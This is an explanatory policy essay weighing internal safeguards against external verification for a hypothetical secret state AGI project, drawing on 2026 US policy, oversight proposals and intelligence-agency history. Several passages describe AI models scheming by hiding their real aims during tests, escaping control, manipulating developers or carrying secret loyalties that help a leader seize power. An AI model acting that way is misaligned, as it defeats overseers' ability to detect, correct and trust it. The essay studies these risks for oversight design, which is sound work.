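# Can internal checks replace external verification of a secret AGI project?

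## What a secret AGI project is and what checks on it are for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A secret AGI project is a state-run or state-directed effort to build AGI in which the state classifies the project's existence, abilities or risks. A project that the government has publicly announced is still secret in this sense if its safety test results are classified. The definition also covers a private company that builds AGI under government direction and classification.

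The leadership is the person or small group that directs the project and controls the appointments, clearances and classification around it. In the United States, that would probably be the president and a few senior officials.

An internal check is any safeguard that operates within the state that runs the project. It is an executive check if the leadership can appoint or remove the people who carry it out, such as an inspector general (an official who audits an agency from inside the government) or the project's own safety team. If the leadership cannot dismiss them, as with a legislative committee or a court, it is a separate-branch check. External verification means that people who answer to another state or to an international body establish facts about the project, wherever they work. A foreign inspector stationed inside the project is therefore external, while a private auditor from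 the project's own country who needs the leadership's clearance for access is not.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

People in Silicon Valley talked about a "Manhattan Project" for AI for years before any official body took up the idea. The first formal recommendation came in November 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended, first on its list, that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members of the Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, voted to approve the report. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch multiyear authority and funding to contract with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would also give the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the system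 that lets defense orders go ahead of suppliers' other orders.

Neither action concerns oversight. The commissioners did not write that the program should be secret, but their comparison to the Manhattan Project suggests secrecy. That project was a military effort to build the atomic bomb, and its directors hid it from the public and from nearly all of Congress. The commissioners' definition of AGI also contains two different standards. They described systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, then added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A government auditor might hope to understand a system that meets only the lower standard, but a system that meets the higher one would be better than the auditor at auditing.

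*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the fullest case for preparing such a project. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. Harris and Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, from AI researchers to former special forces operators. They concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab, so an advance in a private lab may help the Chinese government before it helps the American one. They also argued that security cannot be added later, because secure data centers and supply chains take years to build. The evidence that every leading lab has been penetrated is uneven. The public cases they cite, including a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and a phishing campaign against OpenAI staff,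 show serious attempts and some successes, but not penetration of every lab. Much of the other evidence comes from unnamed insiders.

Harris and Harris wrote that superintelligence would concentrate power in ways that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for", and they wanted mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command to stop any one person or group from wielding it unchecked. That is an odd model because, as Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful as a warning about single individuals with enormous responsibility, and she sees the same danger in the heads of AI companies who decide when to release a model. In a state project, one person could end up with authority over both nuclear launches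 and model releases.

The main alternative on offer is the Apollo program. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, note that the bomb project and the moon program each consumed about 0.4 percent of American economic output a year, roughly $100 billion in today's terms. The difference lay in how the government ran them. The first was classified, military and aimed at a single weapon; the second was public, civilian and rich in by-products. Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, a former head of AI at the Pentagon, offer several arguments against copying the first:

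- Secrecy breeds distrust. By their count nuclear power has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with weapons cost it the public's confidence.
- Secret, centralized development would put power in few hands, while democracy depends on spreading it.
- A crash program would invite a race in building power plants and data centers, which is the kind of construction China does well.
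- Countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by using it widely, and a locked-up AGI would reach few users.

These are good reasons against a fully closed project, but they do less to answer the worry about theft. Chessen and Martell accept that costly models are national assets that must be protected from it, so an Apollo-style program would still have guarded rooms. If officials classified what the best models can do, or how they might fail, the program would be a secret AGI project in the sense used here, and somebody would still have to check what went on inside.

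### What is publicly known in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the public knows of no such national project in the United States or anywhere else. This is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be on most subjects, because a well-kept secret project would also be unknown to the public. But the visible facts are consistent with there being no such project. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names three private companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as the clear leaders in advanced AI. At the end of October, Ackerman (2026) was still arguing in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that the state should take such companies over. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, but he was describing the AI race as a whole.

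The American government's control over what private companies release has grown. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for testing the most capable models, with a clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice the whole public lost access for just under three weeks. On June 26 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July it received approval for a broad launch. By early August the administration had reportedly finished the rules of the "voluntary framework", but it declined to publish them.

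The Center for American Progress, a progressive advocacy group, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter more mildly calls it a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

In October Trump set up a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate federal policy. National intelligence director Jay Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and the group reports to the president and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends in February 2027. *White House's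 AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group had also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, whose topics include "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that one member is building a system for labs to report breaches and other incidents to the government, but that members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting.

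None of this amounts to a state AGI project, since companies still choose what to build and the task force coordinates policy. But it gives some idea of what oversight might look like if a project began tomorrow. The rules for releasing models are unpublished, and the task force answers to the president. These are executive checks in the sense used above.

China's visible policy, if anything, leans toward openness. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese developers distribute open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as part of a deliberate strategy that the state backs with policy and capital. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes developers who compete on several kinds of AI progress, pushed by industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. Neither finding rules out a classified project alongside this open work.

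### Why a government might hide it

The risk of theft is the main reason advocates give for a closed project. The valuable part of a trained model is its weights, the learned numbers that let it run, which fit in a file of some terabytes. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* explains that anyone with unrestricted access to that file can easily copy it. The article uses a scale of security levels from the research organization RAND. The top level must protect against the best cyber-espionage agencies, which can deploy more than 1,000 people, recruit insiders, tamper with hardware and monitor a building's power use for clues. The defenses would resemble those of existing intelligence sites: sealed buildings, computers with no outside connection, and compartmentation, which limits each cleared person to the secrets needed for their own task. Vetting would be harder than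 in the 1940s because, by some measures, nearly half of the top researchers are originally from China.

But the threat of theft justifies less secrecy than people tend to assume. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules need only cover the small groups who work directly on the most advanced models, since most laboratory work requires no direct access to the full weights. A government could therefore guard the weights and still tell its legislature, or even a rival, that the project exists and how its tests turned out. The risk of theft is a poor reason to hide a safety report from a cleared committee, although some test results would help an attacker, so it is not always easy to decide what to share.

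Rivals' reactions are another reason. A state that believed its adversary was close to AGI could justify almost any effort to infiltrate or wreck the project. Harris and Harris describe a scenario in which a rival watches an American lab get close, steals what it needs, quietly sabotages the lab's further work and finishes building AGI at home. They also want an American project to disrupt similar projects abroad, so both sides would have something to hide. Secrecy may delay such a clash, but it may also make it worse, because a rival that discovers a hidden project will wonder what else is hidden. For that reason, Chessen and Martell would rather present AGI as an open, peaceful scientific endeavor.

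Opposition at home is another motive for secrecy. Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) cites a poll, reported by the journalism institute Poynter, in which 68 percent of respondents backed a bill to slow AI down. The figure is second-hand and isn't about a government project in particular, but leaders who expected similar opposition would have a motive to keep quiet. Unlike secrecy against thieves and rivals, which is aimed at foreigners, this secrecy is aimed at voters and the legislators who represent them, so it deliberately disables a check by a separate branch of government.

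A project could also become secret without anyone deciding that it should. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) observe that the most advanced systems will run first inside the organizations that develop them, and that competition gives developers a reason to keep more for their own use rather than release it. They wrote about companies, but noted that many of the same concerns would remain if companies merged with a government project. Some AI researchers go further and argue that the most powerful systems should not be trained in secret at all.

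### Three jobs for a check

The first job of internal checks is to find technical errors. Suppose a model has learned to hide its real aims during tests, and engineers are about to let it write the training code for its successor. Stix and colleagues call this behavior scheming, meaning that the model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They warn that a scheming model doing AI research could gather access and resources unnoticed. Catching it takes technical skill and close contact with the model.

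The second purpose is to restrain the leadership. Suppose the model works perfectly, and the head of government orders the engineers to make it obey him personally, even after he leaves office. A test for malfunctions won't detect this, because the model is working as designed. To stop him, someone must learn of the order, have the authority to block it, and keep their post after doing so.

The third purpose of checks is to assure outsiders. Suppose the model is sound and the leader law-abiding, but a rival state fears that the system will be able to disable its missiles. The rival may sabotage the project, rush its own, or strike first. Its fear would be plausible, since Harris and Harris make AI-powered "denial capabilities" a key objective of an American project. They black out the passage describing these capabilities in the published version, so a foreign reader learns that there is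 reason to worry but can't find out how much. To calm such a reader, a check has to produce evidence the reader would believe, and a promise from the suspected state will seldom be enough.

A check can do one of these jobs well and another not at all. A first-rate safety team inside the project may well catch the scheming model, because the team is closest to the evidence. It has much less power against a leader who can dismiss its members, and by improving reliability it may even make the system more useful to him. The rival gains nothing from the team's work, because it cannot see the findings and would have little reason to trust them. Judges might strike down the order for personal obedience if somebody brought it to them, but they cannot find a flaw in a trained model by reading briefs. Foreign inspectors might settle the rival's fear about one particular capability without ever learning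 whom the system obeys.

The unpublished American framework shows the same gap on a small scale. The tests behind it may be excellent, but the Center for American Progress complains that the framework reassures neither allies nor adversaries. The critics are surely right on that point, whatever one thinks of their view of the administration, because people who cannot see how officials judge a model can rely on little except their opinion of the officials.

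Whether internal checks can replace external verification is best judged job by job, by asking whether people inside the state can do what foreign or international inspectors would otherwise have to do. With no known AGI project to study, the closest evidence comes from intelligence agencies, which have long worked in secret under inspectors general, legislative committees and courts. Those agencies have failed in well-documented ways, and reformers have tried to fix the causes, so it also matters which failures have persisted despite the reforms. Failures that reform fixed count in favor of trusting internal checks with AGI, but a failure that came back after lawmakers and officials had identified it and legislated against it would probably come back in an AGI project as well.

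## The case for internal checks

The engineers who work with a model in a secret project will probably be the first to know if it starts to behave dangerously. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) bases much of its scheme on this point. Thieves could take the model during training, or it could escape its developers' control or start manipulating them, before anyone outside the building knew it existed. An engineer who notices can act within minutes, while a foreign inspector would first have to be invited, agree on which rooms to visit and travel to the site. If the data center has no outside connection, nobody can halt the training run remotely.

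Insiders can also inspect models more thoroughly. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) expect a single leading project to know far more than anyone else about planting and detecting hidden behavior in models. They cite an experiment in which teams with access to the training data found an objective hidden in a model, while a team that could only query the model missed it. An auditor with full access may therefore catch problems that an independent auditor with poor access would miss, even if the first auditor's own independence is doubtful.

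Internal checks also help keep the project secret. The people who run them already hold clearances, so the project does not have to admit anyone new, and a rival learns nothing unless one of them leaks information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, similarly argues that whistleblowers at AI companies can go to auditors who are independent of senior management but still part of the company, without spreading information that could itself do harm.

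A state project would also face less pressure to weaken its own safety rules. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that competition pushes private developers to do this, and that Anthropic's policy expressly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead. A single national project would have no domestic competitor, so it could fix one set of danger thresholds and stop when it reached them. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the project would still have foreign competitors, which are presumably why the government started it.

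### Seven features for a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance about how the American government could make a single AGI project safer, without taking a side on whether there should be one. She proposes seven features. The first is that technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased the computing power used for a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a listed set of dangerous capabilities. The reports would go to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch and two internal oversight teams, which would make it harder for one manager to withhold bad news. For emergencies, she borrows from CRITIC, a system that American agencies set up in 1959 to rush urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one.

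An engineer who disagreed with a decision could have a representative take the case to a panel of technical experts without revealing the engineer's name, and could appeal the result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs a process like this. The weakness of such a process is that the law may not protect the people who use it. According to the government's Office of Special Counsel, nobody has yet tested whether whistleblower statutes do. The statute for contractors covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the danger.

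The pause rules are bolder. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model so that it could not sway them. The person who called the halt would then have to justify it to the oversight teams within an hour, and to the board and a senior official within several more. The president could also order a halt. Restarting would be harder, because the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The board would also require one before a training run began, after its main phase, before staff used the model internally, and before the model gained access to new systems or data. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could abuse the power to pause, and offers a weaker version in which staff request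 a halt and the overseers answer quickly. She also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to stop for long periods, and she thinks it should accept that.

The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and an act of Congress would give it power to forbid larger training runs and risky internal uses. Hastings-Woodhouse models it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. Her board could bind the project rather than only make recommendations, as the nuclear board does. If the law also protected its members from dismissal, the board could stop a head of government from training a model its experts thought unsafe. But she limits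 the board to technical safety and puts the concentration of power outside the scope of her paper, so the board would have no clear ground to object if a leader wanted a reliable model to obey him personally.

Two teams with different duties would work under the board. An audit team would check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether the rules worked. It could be a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Under a 1978 law, inspectors general can demand an agency's records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from whistleblowers. The Pentagon's inspector general also reports to Congress twice a year, so some findings would reach people outside the executive branch. But ordinary inspectors general lack the technical skill for this work, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants specialists who would attack the project's safety methods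 to find out how they fail.

The risk monitoring team would estimate, at each checkpoint, the probability of each kind of disaster if the project went ahead. It would be separate from the teams that manage risk because people who have to choose between speed and safety will be tempted to skew the estimate. A 1983 National Research Council report, largely about hazardous chemicals, warned against blurring the two tasks but did not recommend separate staffs, because separated teams may stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends them anyway, with frequent meetings, because the stakes are higher and the fear of foreign rivals would distort judgment. This is probably the most useful idea in her scheme, but it has a serious gap. As she acknowledges, there is no established method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the team's estimates might be guesses, even if they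 are independent.

According to Schuett's work on companies, good auditors would look for capabilities that nobody had tested, sit in on the meetings where developers discuss test results, and ask whether staff were following the purpose of the safety policy or only its formal requirements. This work is valuable because developers often test their own models and have reasons to play down alarming results. Schuett also warns that senior managers find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing. He concludes that companies need internal auditors as a first step and external ones as a complement.

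The last three features deal with rivals and automation. An intelligence and planning division would track foreign projects and prepare for crises such as a threat of war, the theft of the model or a coup from inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep it separate from the builders, who might otherwise exaggerate a rival's progress to justify haste. The plan also prepares for external checks. A separate project at a national laboratory would develop ways to verify a future treaty, because she thinks an agreement between adversaries will not last unless each can check on the other. Finally, the board would approve a plan for using AI systems in the project's own research, which would limit their authority and how much they could speed up the work. If they made research 30 times faster, she notes, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours on oversight.

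### Safeguards against the project's own leaders

Davidson and colleagues examine the problem that Hastings-Woodhouse sets aside: how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in a democracy. A leader might have AI systems that openly obey only him, or secretly loyal systems that appear to serve the law while advancing his interests. If a government centralizes AI development, Davidson and colleagues want it to centralize as little as possible, for instance by working with companies rather than nationalizing them. They want legislative committees and courts to oversee the project, ideally with allied governments. Written rules would forbid using the project's AI for personal or party gain, and the legislature might have to approve appointments and removals at the top.

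They also propose technical safeguards that would work against senior insiders:

- Different human teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code, so that nobody could plant a loyalty alone.
- Staff would take a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and store it in several places, which would reveal later tampering.
- Auditors would examine the model's internals, its training data and the history of its code. Davidson and colleagues would prefer independent auditors from outside the project.
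- Developers would train the AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and to alert independent parties if someone asked.

The refusals and alerts are a new kind of internal check, since they would give the model the role of an official who refuses illegal orders. They would fail if the leader obtained a version of the model without those guardrails. Davidson and colleagues admit that this is hard to prevent, because technical staff routinely retrain models for research and any retraining could remove the guardrails.

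They also concede that if one project had a large lead, its own audits for secret loyalties would be unreliable, partly because the AI systems doing the auditing might share the loyalty. A powerful leader could also remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They still expect safeguards to help, because a leader could not remove all of them alone and would find it harder to justify removing those that impose little burden. They add that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy chance came along. This last argument is persuasive for a leader who drifts toward a coup, but much less so for one who plans it.

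The table sets out what each safeguard would do and which of the three jobs it would serve.

| Safeguard | What it sees | Who hears from it | What it can stop | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hastings-Woodhouse** | | | | |
| Reports and dissent channel | Test results, engineers' concerns | Board, senior officials, oversight teams | Nothing by itself | Technical error |
| Staff pause | A training run in progress | Oversight teams, then the board | The run, for a short time | Technical error |
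| Board | Safety cases, data centers, staff | Project leadership | Larger runs, risky internal uses | Technical error; leadership in part |
| Audit team | Whether safety rules work | Board; Congress too, if an inspector general | Nothing by itself | Technical error; leadership in part |
| Risk monitoring team | Likelihood of disaster | Board | Nothing by itself | Technical error |
| Intelligence and planning division | Rivals' progress | Policy officials | Nothing by itself | None directly |
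| Verification project | Methods for checking a treaty | Government, perhaps foreign partners | Nothing by itself | Prepares to assure outsiders |
| Automated research plan | Work that AI systems do | Board | Research beyond agreed limits | Technical error |
| **Davidson and colleagues** | | | | |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Model, training data, code | Developers, officials, legislators | Nothing by itself | Technical error; leadership |
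| Divided duties and fingerprints | Changes to the model | Other teams | Tampering by one person | Leadership |
| Refusals and alerts by the AI | Requests for help with a coup | Independent parties | The help | Leadership |
| Committees and courts | What the project discloses | Legislators, judges | Appointments, unlawful uses | Leadership |

None of the purely domestic safeguards would assure a rival state. Davidson and colleagues would like to involve allied governments, which might reassure one another, but those governments would be external verifiers.

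### The nearest existing arrangement

In June 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up the closest thing the United States has to an official internal check on advanced AI (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

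The testers therefore see one kind of capability, in models that companies choose to submit, and they report to other members of the executive branch. The order gives them no power to stop a release, though the export controls on Anthropic's models showed that the government has other means. The order also does little to find technical errors, because a high score in hacking shows that a model is powerful, not whether it is faulty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in federal policy from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security against outside threats. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks. A secret AGI project would expose a more basic gap, because the 30 days count back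 from a planned release, and a project that kept its model to itself would never plan one.

A presidential memorandum that Trump signed three days later is more relevant because it covers AI that national security agencies use themselves. The agencies must ensure that their systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate lawfully. A model that obeyed one official in everything could meet the first four requirements. Only the lawfulness requirement would count against it, and the executive branch's own lawyers would be the first to interpret that requirement.

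Critics of the order mostly object to its secrecy. More than four months after the order, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the unpublished framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for assuring outsiders, since an ally cannot test a model it is not allowed to have. In a hypothetical domestic example from the Center for American Progress, officials secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats. Nothing in the published order rules this out. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which officials keep the tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, that tells developers whether they face a review.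 Export controls on hardware already use public measures such as processor speed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a more detailed proposal. It objects that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has the expertise and position to catch its mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research and development centers, which universities or nonprofits typically run. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers would run the classified tests, keep full logs, and report whether a model exceeds each threshold, falls short of it, or has an undetermined result. The NSA director would still make the final decision. The Federation estimates the cost at roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50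 million a year after that.

This would clearly help find errors in the tests, at little cost. It would do less for a state project. The centers are independent of AI companies because the companies don't pay them, but the Defense Department does, and they must fully disclose their work to their sponsoring agency. If the Defense Department ran the AGI project, the assessors would depend on the developer for their budget, which is the conflict of interest that the proposal avoids in the private sector. In *Check Before Launch*, Third Way prefers either a federal center for AI standards or a new kind of licensed private auditor. The administration has so far relied on promises. In September 2026, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

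### Three times that insiders prevailed

These are mostly plans. The better evidence for internal checks is that people inside secret American programs have sometimes changed them against strong resistance.

In March 2004 a small group of Justice Department lawyers forced the president to change a surveillance program that few people knew about. After September 11, 2001, George W. Bush had authorized the NSA to collect some international communications of people in the United States without warrants, along with telephone and internet records in bulk. He renewed the authorization about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general certified that it was lawful. At first, one lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, wrote the legal opinions supporting the program. Jack Goldsmith took over that office in October 2003, and he and a colleague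 concluded that the opinions did not support everything the NSA was doing.

Attorney General John Ashcroft fell seriously ill on March 4, 2004, and his deputy, James Comey, took over his powers and refused to certify the program. On March 10 the White House counsel and chief of staff went to Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature, but he also refused. The next day Bush renewed the program with his counsel's signature instead. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several others then prepared to resign. After speaking to Comey and Mueller on March 12, Bush agreed to make changes, and within two weeks the NSA had stopped collecting internet records in bulk. In his memoir Bush recalled thinking of the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when Richard Nixon lost his attorney general and deputy attorney general in one evening.

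The lawyers won about five months after Goldsmith arrived, and within two days of the threats to resign. By then, the program had run for almost two and a half years. The bulk collection of internet records resumed in July 2004 with the approval of the secret surveillance court. The lawyers had secured a firmer legal basis, but the public did not learn of the program until December 2005.

In the 2007 intelligence estimate on Iran, American analysts contradicted in writing both their government's line and their own earlier judgment. In 2005 the intelligence agencies had stated with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In October 2007 President Bush was warning that a nuclear-armed Iran could lead to a third world war. On December 3 the agencies published the main findings of the new estimate. They had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons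 program in the fall of 2003, and moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. Officials had spent months checking whether Iran had planted the new intelligence that arrived that year. Bush later wrote that the estimate had tied his hands on military action.

Circumstances helped the analysts. The failure over Iraq's supposed weapons was recent, new rules required them to state their sources and confidence more carefully, and senior officials expected the conclusion to leak if they did not publish it. Critics complained, with some justice, that the headline finding drew attention away from Iran's continuing enrichment of uranium, which is the hardest part of making a bomb. The day after the estimate was published, Israel's defense minister said he believed Iran had resumed its weapons work. International inspectors, who did not work for the American government, broadly supported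 the estimate eight years later. In December 2015 they reported that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and some separate activities afterward.

The campaign for safer nuclear weapons is the closest of the three to an AGI project, because the danger was technical and the engineers understood it before anyone else. Sandia National Laboratories designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. By the early 1970s its engineers had found that the heat of an accident could damage older electrical systems unpredictably, possibly sending current to the detonators. Their remedy combined "strong links", switches that block power until they receive a unique signal, with "weak links", parts that a fire would disable early, leaving the weapon inoperable.

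In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the government's weapons officials urging them to refit or retire the older weapons on bombers. Robert Peurifoy, the engineer behind the letter, kept arguing for this for the rest of his career. New weapons began to include the modern electrical safety system in 1977, but the military was reluctant to spend money on old ones. In September 1980 a B-52 bomber with nuclear weapons aboard caught fire in North Dakota, and a strong wind happened to keep the flames away from them. The decisive change came only in 1990, when the heads of the weapons laboratories raised the problem with senators and the *Washington Post* reported it in May. In June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered one type of missile off the bombers on alert. That December a panel of three physicists under Sidney Drell, working for the House Armed Services Committee,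 confirmed the engineers' concerns and found that only about half the stockpile had that system.

More than 15 years passed between Fowler's letter and Cheney's order. The engineers were right, had full access, and had written to the proper officials, but for most of that time this was not enough. No weapon detonated by accident in those years, partly because of luck.

### Would an automated project give insiders the same power?

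These three cases are a small and unusual sample, since internal checks that worked quietly may still be secret, as may those that failed. But the insiders who prevailed shared some advantages that the staff of an AGI project may or may not have.

One advantage these objectors had was that the leadership needed them. Bush could get a signature from someone else in a day, but he could not easily replace the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI in an election year. Peurifoy's team had knowledge that the Air Force lacked, and Sandia's engineers worked for a contractor, so generals who disliked their advice could not simply dismiss them. A highly automated project would weaken this advantage. Davidson and colleagues argue that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and that advanced AI could end this dependence by replacing them with systems loyal to one person.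 If AI systems did most of the research, a mass resignation of engineers might inconvenience the leader for a few weeks, or not at all. The staff would have the most leverage early on, while the project still needed them, but they would probably have less to object to then.

The insiders could also point to a duty. The attorney general had to certify the surveillance program, the analysts had professional standards, and the Sandia engineers had numerical limits for the risk of an accidental detonation. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would supply something similar if Congress created it. Executive Order 14409 does not, because under its closing provisions it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The events of 2004 suggest that a duty is weak without a penalty, since the White House got around the missing certification within a day and gave way only when officials were about to resign.

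The insiders in these cases also had an outside audience. Resignations would have alerted Congress and the press in 2004, much of the Iran estimate's effect came from its publication, and the Sandia engineers made little progress on the older weapons until legislators and reporters took an interest. A small, strictly compartmented project could deny its staff this audience. Fewer people would know enough to object, and each would be easier to identify afterward. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a military AI project should involve enough people for whistleblowers to notice a coming coup and warn outsiders, which conflicts with the security argument for keeping it small. AI systems that raise alerts themselves might replace some of the missing people, but only if the leadership allowed them to contact someone outside.

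Time may be the hardest condition to meet. The surveillance dispute took months and the weapons campaign took well over a decade, while Hastings-Woodhouse plans for emergencies that unfold in hours. AI auditors could work as fast as AI researchers and would help greatly with ordinary errors. They would be less useful if the leader being checked controlled them, or if they shared a hidden loyalty with the systems they were checking.

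A government could recreate some of these conditions. It could keep people in jobs that AI could do, require their signatures by law before each major step, and give them a protected right to speak to legislators. Davidson and colleagues recommend that employees keep their influence over AI development even after machines could replace them. These measures would slow the project, and its leaders would have to accept them early, before they had a strong reason to refuse.

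## How checks that depend on one leadership fail together

If one person can remove all of Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards, having several of them adds less protection than it appears to. Engineers call the loss of several safeguards to a single event a common-cause failure. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 emergency generators, so others could take over if one broke, but the tsunami of March 2011 left only one of them working.

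In a secret AGI project, the leadership could play the part of the flood. The argument that internal checks cannot replace external verification goes roughly as follows:

1. Every internal check needs things that the leadership controls: posts, clearances, information, money and permission to publish.
2. The leadership can withdraw these things, and the law does not reliably stop it.
3. A leadership that intends a serious abuse has a reason to withdraw them from every check that might notice.
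4. One decision can therefore disable all the internal checks, and adding more of them removes little of the risk.
5. People who answer to another state do not depend on the leadership for their posts, their pay or their freedom to speak, so their check can survive that decision.

The claim about motive is convincing when the leader is the danger, but less so for technical errors, because a president gains nothing from a model that deceives him and would normally want his safety team to catch it. Even then, a finding that a model is unsafe could delay the project by months in a race against a rival, and governments have dismissed intelligence analysts over unwelcome findings that involved no accusation of wrongdoing. The claims about control depend on what the law allows, which in the United States has changed considerably since January 2025.

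### Appointment and removal

The most direct way for a leader to weaken a check is to dismiss the people who run it, and the Supreme Court made this easier for the president on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the justices ruled six to three that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing at will the members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection. Since 1914, the law had allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), President Trump alleged none of these when he removed Rebecca Slaughter and a colleague, but wrote that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities.

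The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses part of that power must answer to him. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar bodies at will. Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reports that in October the justices declined to hear a case from a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, who had asked whether her own protection survived.

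The Federal Reserve, the central bank, is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court refused to let Trump remove Fed governor Lisa Cook while her lawsuit continues. Trump had accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The majority relied on the country's tradition of shielding central banking from politics and ruled that she was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow. It is also provisional, because Trump may try again with the proper procedure. A new AI safety board would have no comparable history.

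Under *Slaughter*, if private contractors trained the models, the president could probably dismiss the members of Hastings-Woodhouse's board even if the statute protected them. A board that halted the contractors' work would be enforcing an act of Congress against private parties, which the Court treats as executive power. The justices left some room for bodies that exercise no executive power, so Congress might still be able to protect the members of a board that only investigated and advised. Legislators may therefore have to choose between giving the board power to halt work and protecting its members from dismissal.

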